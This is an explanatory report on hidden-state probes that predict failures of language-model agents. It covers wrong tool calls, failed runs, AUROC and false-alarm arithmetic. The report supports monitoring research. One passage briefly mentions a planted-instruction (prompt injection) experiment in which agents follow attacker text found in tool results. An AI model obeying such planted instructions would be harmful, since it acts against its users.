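# Hidden-state probes as failure monitors for deployed language-model agents

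## What is a hidden-state failure monitor?

A hidden-state failure monitor is a small program that runs beside a language-model agent and uses numbers inside the model to estimate whether the agent's current attempt at a task will fail. When the estimate passes a limit the operator has set, the monitor halts the attempt, makes the agent try again or calls a person. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns. In each turn, the model writes an action, such as a search query, a click or a shell command. A tool or website, called the environment, carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model. One complete attempt at one task is a run, which papers also call a trajectory, an episode or a rollout.

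People usually monitor agents for failure because a failing run can use a lot of time and many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) before anyone learns that it failed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. Some actions are also hard to undo. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), written at a bank, gives the examples of placing a trade and sending a client instruction.

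### One run, turn by turn

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop that later work on failure monitors has used as a test bed. It holds 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent can search or click buttons, and the run ends when it buys something. A program then scores the purchase from 0 to 1 based on how many of the requested attributes and options the product has and whether its price is under the limit, and lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. Only a score of 1 counts as success.

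*ReAct* (2022), a paper about having agents write out their reasoning between actions, includes a short failed run by an agent that doesn't do this. The agent is asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. In turn 1 it searches for roughly those words, and the top result is a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps at $85. In turn 2 it clicks that product, and the item page shows the price and a choice of flavours. In turn 3 it clicks "Buy Now", and it scores 0.125. A second agent, prompted to write out its reasoning, rejects the strawberry crisps, opens a different product, chooses apple cinnamon and the pack of sixteen, and scores 1.0.

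The failing shopping run contains no error message. Every click was legal, and the shop's responses were normal. Some failures are much easier to see from outside. In a simulated household, also in *ReAct*, an agent tries to clean a knife before walking to the sink, gets the reply "Nothing happens", and then cycles through the same few commands. A rule that counts such replies would catch this failure but miss the shopping one. A second model or a person could read the shopping text carefully and notice that $85 is more than $50. Hidden-state monitors are based on the idea that the agent's own model has already computed something useful, which a much smaller program can detect.

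A hidden-state failure monitor reads some of the model's hidden states. To produce its next word, a language model passes every token of the text so far through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models concerned here. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand long, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The instruction, the results page and the agent's own clicks all produce hidden states, so even a three-turn run has an enormous number of them, of which a monitor uses a handful. Whoever runs the model can record its hidden states, but a customer who uses a closed model through an ordinary text interface cannot.

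In turn 2 of the shopping run, a probe can read a hidden state before the action, after the results page has loaded but before the model has written its click. Tatsat and Shater probe at this point, averaging over the last 32 tokens before the action. This leaves the most time to intervene, but the action is still undetermined because models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same state can precede a good click or a bad one.

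A probe can also read the hidden state at the action's last token, after the model has written the click but before the shop receives it. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, and Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, both use this position. The hidden state now reflects the action the model chose, and an operator who briefly delays the action can still block it.

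The probe can also take its reading after the tool result, once the page with the strawberry crisps has arrived. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) monitors an agent's first request after it has taken in a tool result. There is more evidence by then, but the click has already happened. In a simple loop, this moment also comes just before the next action, so a reading "after the result" and one "before the action" can use the same tokens and differ only in what the probe has to predict.

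### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state while the language model itself stays unchanged. Most of the probes in this field are logistic regressions. Write h for the hidden state, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for one further number. Then

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid converts w·h + b to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had three numbers instead of thousands, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights w = (0.8, −0.6, 1.0) and b = −1.2. Then w·h = 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.7, adding b gives 1.5, and the score is sigmoid(1.5), about 0.82. A second run with h = (0.5, 1, 0.2) gives w·h = 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, so its score is sigmoid(−1.2), about 0.23. With the limit at 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm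 only on the first run.

The weights come from examples. Let y be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let s be the probe's score. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ y·log(s) + (1 − y)·log(1 − s) ] + λ‖w‖².

The sum penalizes confident wrong scores most heavily. The last term penalizes large weights, which is important because the probe has several thousand weights and only some hundreds of runs to train on, so it could otherwise fit chance patterns in those runs. Although the score looks like a probability, it is calibrated only if about 82 out of 100 runs with a score of 0.82 fail. A monitor can be useful even with poorly calibrated scores, as long as failures score higher than successes.

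Some probes read features computed from the hidden state instead of the hidden state itself. Tatsat and Shater first pass the hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts it into a long list of features. Most of these features are zero, and people can name some of them. On held-out data from the dataset they trained on, their probes on raw hidden states predicted better. They still used the autoencoder because it lets a reviewer look up which features produced an alarm.

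### From recorded runs to a working monitor

Ruan and colleagues describe the whole construction, and most others follow some version of it.

They first collected runs with known outcomes. Three small open models each attempted 200 WebShop instructions four times, for a total of 800 runs per model, and the environment's own success check labeled each run. They then fed the recorded text through the same model again to recover the hidden states.

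The next step is to split the runs into training and test data, which must be done by task rather than by run. If two attempts at the banana-chip instruction went into training and two into testing, the probe could learn that banana-chip runs tend to fail and do well on the test by recognising the instruction. Ruan and colleagues therefore score every run with a probe trained on no runs of that task. They also divide the tasks into 20% for setting thresholds, 20% for tuning and 60% for the final test.

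Ruan and colleagues choose a layer by fitting a probe at each of several layers and keeping the one that best separates failures from successes. They use layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 14 for Llama-3.2-3B and 28 for Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they chose the layer on a separate pilot set so that the later test data would not influence the choice. They then fit one logistic probe for each of the first six turns, using only the runs still in progress at that turn, which takes little compute.

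The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Ruan and colleagues set their thresholds using the scores of successful runs in the threshold-setting portion of the data, so that a chosen share of successes, such as 90%, gets through. Their monitor checks a run up to six times, and any check could stop a good run, so they choose the six thresholds jointly. A monitor also needs a response to an alarm, and theirs aborts the run.

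Gao points out that an operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores over a run or a task, and a threshold, rather than a probe's accuracy figure. Two monitors that use the same probe can therefore behave quite differently if their rules or thresholds differ.

### What papers call failure

A probe built this way can predict properties other than failure, because the labels determine what it predicts. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applies linear probes to the hidden states of coding agents to predict properties of the program being written, including programs the agent will write only much later. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used that project's recorded runs, with different labels, to test failure probes.

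Papers that predict failure use the word for quite different events. For Ruan and colleagues, it means that the whole task fails, regardless of what happened along the way.

Yeats and colleagues ask whether a single tool call is wrong. They use the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with a checking program that recognises six kinds of error: output that the software cannot parse, an argument of the wrong data type, an invented tool or parameter name, a call where none was needed, a missing argument, and an argument of the right type with the wrong value. Ordinary software can catch some of these, but it is unlikely to catch a plausible wrong value, such as a correctly formatted date that is off by a week. Tatsat and Shater consider another failure, in which the model omits a required call. When they replayed 760 recorded episodes with the open model GPT-OSS 20B, it left out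 the tool call at 34.2% of the steps that required one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also uses a linear probe to predict whether a tool is needed.

Monitors in another group of papers predict unsafe actions. In Gao's main agent experiment, an attacker plants instructions in the tool result, and the label is whether the agent then carries them out.

These events can occur separately. In the strawberry crisps example, every call was well formed but the task failed. An agent that opens the wrong product and then goes back has made a bad call, but the run may still succeed. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty about one step from the failure of the whole run, and uses the first critical error that the agent does not correct as its marker. An agent that books the right flight but also forwards the user's mail to a stranger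 has completed the task but acted unsafely. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) similarly separates the correctness of a tool action from safety, because a model may represent a planted instruction internally and still not act safely.

This report covers failed tasks and wrong tool calls. It discusses unsafe actions only where experiments on them, such as Gao's, are relevant to alarms in general.

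### Ten runs and three numbers

Suppose an agent attempts the same task ten times, and a probe scores each run at the end of turn 2. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.6.

| Run | Score | Outcome | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | failed | yes |
| B | 0.84 | failed | yes |
| C | 0.78 | succeeded | yes |
| D | 0.66 | failed | yes |
| E | 0.52 | succeeded | no |
| F | 0.45 | succeeded | no |
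| G | 0.38 | failed | no |
| H | 0.30 | succeeded | no |
| I | 0.21 | succeeded | no |
| J | 0.12 | succeeded | no |

The detection rate is the share of failing runs that trigger an alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that trigger one, here one of six, or about 17%. If every alarm ends a run, the other five successful runs finish, which Ruan and colleagues would call a success recall of 83%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm on run C but also misses the failure in run D, so the detection rate drops to 50%. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all four failures but stops half of the successful runs.

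The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does away with the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a failure and S⁻ that of a success. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Runs A and B outscore all six successes, D outscores five and G three, which makes 20 of 24, or 0.83. A coin would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. Papers like this measure because it does not depend on how common failures are, and so allows comparison between models. It also hides what an operator most wants to know. A monitor that may disturb no more than one sound run in twenty would need a threshold above 0.78 in this table, where it catches half of the failures, and the figure of 0.83 gives no hint of that.

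All ten runs are of the same task, whereas most published figures are calculated from pooled runs of many tasks. A pooled AUROC can be high merely because some tasks are harder than others.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Halting ends the run and saves the resources it would still have used, but if the alarm was false, it loses a run that would have succeeded. Retrying has the agent redo its last action or the entire run, perhaps with a warning or a new strategy. Escalating pauses the run and hands the case to a human, which mainly uses that person's time.

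### Where the idea came from

This line of work began with research on whether models know when they are correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked Anthropic's models how likely their own answers were to be true, and also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. That second predictor was an extra output trained into the model, whereas a probe reads the hidden states of an unchanged model. In conference papers published in 2023, Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, looked for truthfulness in the activations themselves. Probes for single answers followed. In a recent example, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) use a model's hidden states before it starts writing to predict whether it will solve a maths or coding problem. The work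 extended to tools around 2025, when two systems used hidden states to decide when a model should call one, according to *Structured but Silent* (2026). In 2026, Healy and colleagues probed three models for wrong tool choices, Yeats and colleagues extended the method to 18 models, and Ruan and colleagues applied it to whole runs. Kadavath and colleagues had conceded in a 2022 footnote that their predictor might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" rather than what the model itself knows, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues raised much the same objection to failure predictors for agents four years later.

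## What do an agent's hidden states reveal about a coming failure?

Researchers can train a probe to predict an error in the model's next tool call or an outcome dozens of turns later. In both cases, a high AUROC is evidence that the hidden states add information beyond the text only if a predictor given the text alone does worse on the same examples. It is evidence that the probe would work as a monitor in deployment only if the test tasks were absent from the probe's training data. Few studies meet both conditions.

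### Does the next step need a tool?

Tatsat and Shater trained a probe on NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset to predict whether the next step requires a tool call. The dataset holds recorded multi-step conversations with a reference action at every step. The labels come from these reference actions, so the probe learns what the step requires, not what the model is going to do. The monitor compares the probe's score with what the model is about to do. If the score is high and the model is about to answer without calling a tool, the monitor warns of a missed call.

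In one recorded conversation about shares, the probe's score is 0.63 when the user asks for Johnson & Johnson's earnings schedule. The score drops to 0.16 and then 0.04 over the next two steps on the same request.

On held-out Nemotron steps, probes on sparse-autoencoder features correctly identified whether a step needed a tool 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw hidden states were right 81.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma. For GPT-OSS, the feature-based probe found 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that didn't.

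The probe flagged about 258 (75.5%) of the 343 required calls that GPT-OSS left out in the replayed episodes. In the held-out test it recognised 74% of tool-requiring steps, so it seems to work about equally well whether or not the model goes on to make the call. The model may represent the need for a tool and then fail to act on it, but the figure would be the same if the probe only recognised the kind of request that usually needs a tool. Automated labelling described four of the probe's five strongest features for GPT-OSS as responding to numbers, quantities or measurements. A program reading the request could also find these, but Tatsat and Shater did not test one. They also don't say whether steps from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

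The same probes were also tested, without retraining, on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which were certainly new to them. For GPT-OSS, the probe agreed with the reference on 87.7% of steps, compared with 83.6% for the agent's own decisions. For Gemma, the probe agreed on 77.7% and the agent on 87.6%, so an operator would have done better to trust the agent than the probe. Gemma missed only 0.2% of the required calls, so a monitor for missed calls had almost nothing to detect. Instead, Gemma made unnecessary calls, using a tool on 98.5% of the steps that needed none.

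Tatsat and Shater's second probe estimates how much harm the next call could do. They sorted the tools into risk tiers by keywords in their names: 920 mostly read-only tools are low risk, 27 that write or create something are medium, and 21 that log in, send messages or run commands are high. The probe's accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. But 876 of the 987 GPT-OSS test calls were low risk, so always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%. The probe did recognise 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. However, because the tiers depend on the tools' names, a lookup table would give the exact tier as soon as the model had written the name, when an operator could still block the call.

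The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reads every layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The system then begins the model's answer with a sentence that encourages or discourages a tool call, depending on the probe's prediction. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this probe for *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, it reached an AUROC of 0.880 on their benchmark, compared with 0.934 for their own detector, PRISMS.

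PRISMS reads individual neurons, which are single numbers that a layer computes before updating the hidden state. At the end of the prompt, it predicts two errors: calling a tool when none applies (over-calling) and failing to call a required tool. Ke and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on prompts not used to train the probes. AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 for over-calling and from 0.90 to 1.00 for missed calls.

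These figures are very high, partly because of how Ke and colleagues chose the prompts. Each model answered each prompt eight times, starting from the same hidden state each time, so Ke and colleagues kept only the prompts on which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed. An operator can't leave out the borderline prompts, and the probe would presumably do worse on them.

Another weakness of the over-calling prompts is that a program could separate many failures from successes just by checking whether the prompt lists a tool. Some prompts offer no tool, and the rest offer one unsuitable tool. Qwen3-4B made an erroneous call on 53% of the prompts without a tool and on 1% of those with an unsuitable one. For Llama, the rates were 1% and 23%. Ordinary software can also reject any call when there is no tool to call. The baselines in these experiments were other hidden-state probes, so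 the results don't show how well a monitor that reads the text would have done.

The detector needs only one or two neurons for missed calls and between two and sixteen for over-calling, which is what the paper's title refers to. Randomly chosen sets of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, did almost as well, with an AUROC at most 0.011 lower, so the selected neurons aren't special. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found something similar for neurons that supposedly signal invented facts. These neurons detected hallucinations well, but they belonged to large groups of correlated neurons, and the selection was only moderately stable when the data changed.

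PRISMS can also act on its predictions. When the detector predicts an error, the system adds a vector to the model's activations that pushes the model toward or away from calling a tool. Averaged over the six models, over-calling fell from 13.1% to 2.6% of prompts, and correct calls on prompts that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. The detector's choice of prompts matters. On Qwen3-4B, the full system reduced over-calling from 27.1% to 3.4%, but when Ke and colleagues shuffled which prompts received the push, over-calling fell only to 24.3%. Pushing on the neurons with the largest probe weights had no reliable effect, since a neuron can predict an error without helping to cause it.

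### Has the model picked the right tool?

An agent that correctly decides to call a tool can still choose the wrong one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied this choice in twelve models with a method that needs no training. For each tool, they take two or three requests that call for it, record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and average these into a "tool vector". They then compare the hidden state of a new request with every tool vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The closest vector gives the predicted tool. If h is the new hidden state, and v₁ and v₂ are the closest and second-closest tool vectors, then

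gap = cos(h, v₁) − cos(h, v₂).

A small gap means the request is about equally close to two tools, and Wu and colleagues use it as a warning of a wrong tool call.

The tool vectors have some connection to how a model chooses a tool. Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tool vectors to the hidden states of eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and the models switched to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the tool pairs. Without the change, they named that tool in at most 1% of pairs.

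But the agent's hidden states aren't necessary for predicting which tool a request needs. On BFCL, a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector, did about as well from the request alone. When the candidates were ten similar tools, it beat the hidden states on two of three models. Wu and colleagues left each BFCL request out of its own tool vector, so the test covered new requests but not new tools. The prediction is also no better a guide than the agent's own choice. On twenty airline customer-service tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the agent's calls with the tools that the vectors indicated, and the success rate changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models.

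Predicting wrong calls is harder than predicting the right tool. Wu and colleagues compared the gap with three signals from the model's output probabilities on the same requests. The first-token margin is the difference in probability between the first tokens of the two best candidates. The full-name margin is the same difference computed over the whole tool names. The third signal is the probability of the name the model wrote. The table gives the AUROC of each on BFCL.

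| Model | Wrong calls | Gap | First-token margin | Full-name margin | Written name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The gap does better than the first-token margin, which is quick to compute, and the difference is clear on three of the models. With only 13 to 61 errors per model, the gap shows no advantage over the full-name margin, which takes much longer to compute. With so few errors, Wu and colleagues rank the calls by risk and do not set an alarm threshold.

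An earlier abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reported a more striking figure, with Gemma 3 12B and 27B making 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls on the requests with the smallest gap as on those with the largest. The later version counts only 13 wrong calls by the 12B model, so a ratio that large can depend on two or three errors.

### Is the call that the model has written wrong?

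Once the model has written the call, a probe can also use the hidden states of the tool name and the arguments. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) read the final layer at the first token of the tool name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. They feed the result to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that, unlike logistic regression, can learn curved boundaries. On a poster about the same work, they report that methods using the whole call consistently did better than those using a single token.

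The data consist of 2,411 calls per model by five assistants that do calculations such as loan payments and body mass index. A call counts as wrong if its name or arguments differ from the reference. The classifier's accuracy was 86% for GPT-OSS 20B, 74% for Qwen-7B and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines, which use only the agent's outputs, ran each request three times and measured whether the answers agreed. Their accuracy was about 94% or 95% for every model, but the classifier doesn't need the extra attempts.

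Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the calls were correct. The agreement baseline raised almost no false alarms, so nearly all of its errors were failures it missed. For Llama, the baseline was wrong on 6.5% of calls and missed about 27% of the failures, which implies that about 24% of the calls were failures. The same calculation gives about 11% for Qwen. If the classifier faced the same calls, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been about 76% accurate for Llama and 89% for Qwen, beating the classifier on both. The classifier beats this trivial monitor only on GPT-OSS, by about ten points.

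Ke and colleagues provide a more informative figure for the same method. They rebuilt the classifier and tested it on calls in which Qwen3-4B had chosen a suitable tool but sometimes filled in wrong arguments. The rebuilt classifier's AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.886 for PRISMS. Across all six models, PRISMS scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on new prompts. The baselines were again all hidden-state probes.

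Wrong arguments are therefore detectable, but less reliably than a wrong decision about whether to call a tool. The signal is also more spread out: PRISMS needs about 128 neurons to detect wrong arguments, and every layer of Qwen3-4B gave an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. For missed calls, detection became perfect at layer 21 of 36 and stayed perfect in later layers. Ke and colleagues left BFCL out of the argument test because the models made errors on only 3.5% of its calls, so a probe could have improved its score just by detecting which calls came from BFCL.

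### Will the coding agent's program pass its tests?

Other studies try to predict results further ahead than the next call. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* does this for software repair. Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, made 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, benchmarks built from real code repositories. After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the edits had broken a test that used to pass. They then trained linear probes to predict these properties for the current program and for the program up to 50 turns later.

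The best probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna when predicting whether the current program would pass all its tests. Probes on the middle layers worked best. All probes were tested on tasks that did not appear in their training data. Probes trained on one benchmark also kept much of their performance on the other, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78 for the two measures of correctness, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the benchmark they were trained on.

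The paper reports predictions about later programs in most detail for Laguna, using a somewhat different test set. On SWE-Bench Verified, the AUROC was about 0.77 for the present program, 0.55 for the program 25 turns later and 0.52 for the program 50 turns later. On SWE-Bench Pro, it was about 0.82, 0.65 and 0.60. The researchers conclude that the model's hidden states predict edits up to roughly 25 turns before the agent makes them. However, a monitor looking 25 turns ahead on SWE-Bench Verified would do little better than chance.

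The evidence for anticipation is also weaker than it looks. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had 52 turns but only two edits. The program may well be unchanged 25 turns later, so the probe can score above chance without any information about future edits. A hard task also stays hard for all 50 turns, so recognising the task would help the probe predict the label at any distance.

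Predicting whether the present program passes has a similar problem. The tasks start from code that fails the benchmark's tests, so the label is "fails" at every turn before the first edit. A probe could gain a lot just from detecting whether the agent has started editing, which anyone can see in the transcript. The study's only control was a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored 0.50. This rules out the possibility that the probes fit noise, but it does not show how well a text reader would do.

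### Three turns before the failure

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much higher figure, an AUROC of 0.989, for a linear probe that predicted a run's failure three turns in advance. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to write out its reasoning between actions while it explored ALFWorld, a simulated household, through text commands.

Such a figure can arise in a simple way. In tasks like these, an agent that succeeds stops, while an agent that fails often continues until it runs out of turns. A hidden state from a late turn is then likely to belong to a failing run, and a probe could do very well just by estimating how long the run has lasted. The researchers therefore removed the turn number from the hidden states and trained the probe again. The usual way to do this is to fit each number in the hidden state as a straight-line function of the turn number t and keep only what remains:

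h′ = h − (a + c·t),

where a and c are lists of coefficients that the fit determines. After this step, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer.

This control makes it unlikely that the turn number explains the whole result, but it removes only linear effects of t. A hidden state could still contain a signal that switches on after turn 20, for example. The transcript of a failing run also accumulates other signs of trouble, such as the "Nothing happens" replies in the earlier household example. According to the abstract, the probe beat a "behavioral baseline" by a wide margin, but the abstract doesn't specify whether that baseline used the transcript.

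The mean AUROC was 0.99 on types of household task left out of the probe's training data, but only 0.88 to 0.91 on two new collections of runs with different random seeds, and 0.88 to 0.90 on a separate part of ALFWorld. This is somewhat puzzling, because new random seeds ought to be an easier test than new types of task. The probe may have learned something particular to the first collection of runs, which new types of task within that collection would share. An AUROC of about 0.9 is thus a better guide than 0.989 to how well the probe would work in use. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

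The study also found that the hidden-state directions that predicted different kinds of failure were similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.79 with each other. One probe may therefore be enough to detect all of them, but the operator would learn little from its alarm about what had gone wrong. Three turns is also not much warning. Ruan and colleagues try to predict a run's failure from its first turn, which would save far more of the run.

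### Why long reasoning weakens a linear probe

Many current models reason at length in writing before they answer or act. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that this makes failure harder to predict from the prompt. They gave GPT-OSS 20B maths questions at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, took five answers to each question, and used probes to predict whether the most common answer would be right. The study used single questions rather than agent runs, but unlike most agent studies, it compared the probes with a word-based classifier, which weights each word by how rare it is. Both were applied to the same questions, and neither had been trained on the test questions.

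| Reasoning setting | Questions solved | Linear probe | MLP probe | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The last three columns give the AUROC, averaged over three sets of questions. The linear probe's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64 as reasoning increases, while the MLP still reaches 0.76 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still in the hidden state, but a flat boundary no longer separates failures from successes.

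Their other results don't support that explanation very well. When the probes predicted the share of correct answers on a different set of maths questions, the MLP's rank correlation with the true share (1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is none) dropped from 0.44 to 0.11, and the linear probe's from 0.58 to 0.40. On coding problems, the MLP was worse than the linear probe at all three settings. Even in the table, it is behind at medium reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery depends on the task and that the information may really become less accessible.

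The word-based classifier also declined between low and high reasoning, losing 0.10 to the linear probe's 0.14. It doesn't use hidden states, so a change in how the model represents the question can't have caused its decline, and part of the probe's decline may have the same simpler explanation. At the high setting, the model fails on only 8% of the questions, and those failures may depend more on what happens during the reasoning than on the question. If so, no probe that reads only the prompt could predict them. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the model reasons longer on questions that people find hard, including many that it reliably solves, so the length of its reasoning is a poor alternative predictor of failure.

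A monitor can wait until the reasoning is finished. With reasoning switched on, Ke and colleagues compared probes that read the end of the prompt with probes that read the last token before the reasoning ends. They measured average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of failures in the data for a random one. For over-calling on Qwen3-4B, average precision rose from 0.08 at the end of the prompt to 0.68 at the end of the reasoning. Missed calls were already fairly predictable from the prompt, and waiting improved average precision by 0.07 to 0.18 across the Qwen3 models.

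Reasoning also made wrong arguments easier to detect in the finished call. On Qwen3-4B, the AUROC rose from 0.886 without reasoning to 0.934 with it. Waiting for the reasoning to finish uses that turn's reasoning tokens, but an operator can still block the call before the agent acts. The monitor may not need to wait that long. On Qwen3-1.7B, over-calling was still detectable 100 tokens before the reasoning finished, with an average precision of 0.90 instead of 1.00, although the detector then needed 714 neurons instead of 38.

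## How often would such a monitor raise a false alarm?

As the earlier table of ten runs showed, AUROC doesn't measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm. Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold in use. For example, suppose that with one monitor, 80% of failing runs score higher than every successful run, and the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as successful runs. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. With a second monitor, 80% of successful runs score lower than every failing run, and the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as failing runs. Its AUROC is also 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

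If each threshold is set so that 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm, the first monitor detects 81% of the failures, made up of the 80% that stand out and 5% of the rest. The second detects only 25%. Its false alarms are the highest-scoring quarter of the successful runs that look like failures, and only a quarter of the failures score that high.

Gao found a real case in which AUROC and detection moved in opposite directions, using a probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Training the probe to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt at 5% lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. An operator therefore can't pick the better monitor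 by AUROC alone, and there is no reliable way to improve detection at low false-alarm rates.

### What share of the alarms would be right?

Suppose a monitor detects 70% of failing runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful ones. The share of its alarms that are right depends on how often the agent fails. Over 1,000 runs:

| Failing runs | Failures detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
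|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 25 | 93% |
| 100 | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 10 | 7 | 49.5 | 12% |

In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When 1% of runs fail, about seven out of eight alarms interrupt a run that would have succeeded. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.7% while the detection rate stayed the same.

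Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for agent frameworks. At those rates, more than 90% of this monitor's alarms would be right. Single tool calls fail much less often. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B got 13 of 496 calls wrong, and at that rate only 27% of the alarms would be right. As an agent improves, a smaller share of its monitor's alarms will be right, even if the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

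A 5% false-alarm rate is high by the standards of systems that screen users' messages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks, sets its probes and other classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats.

### Repeated checks on the same run

A monitor that checks a run at every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly raises an alarm with probability p, a successful run gets through one check with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the false-alarm rate for the whole run is

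1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, 40% of successful runs would trigger at least one false alarm within ten checks. The coding agents in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* had a median run of 52 turns. At one check per turn, 93% of successful runs of that length would trigger at least one false alarm.

Checks on the same run usually aren't independent. If a task resembles ones that tend to fail, a probe may give it a high score at every turn. If every check raises an alarm on the same successful runs, the false-alarm rate for whole runs equals the rate for a single check, p. If each of the n checks raises an alarm on different successful runs, the rate is np, up to a maximum of 100%. An operator who doesn't know how the checks depend on each other can only say that the rate lies between these two values.

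| Checks per run, 5% false alarms each | Same runs every time | Independent checks | Different runs every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |

In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue (a success recall of 98%) together let between 96% and 98% continue.

An operator could make each of ten checks strict enough to raise a false alarm on only 0.5% of successful runs. At most 5% of successful runs would then have a false alarm, however the checks are correlated. But if the false alarms mostly fall on the same runs, the checks are stricter than necessary and detect fewer failures. It is better to set the threshold using the highest score that each successful run reaches. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so a false alarm rate measured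 on these scores already accounts for the repeated checks and their correlation.

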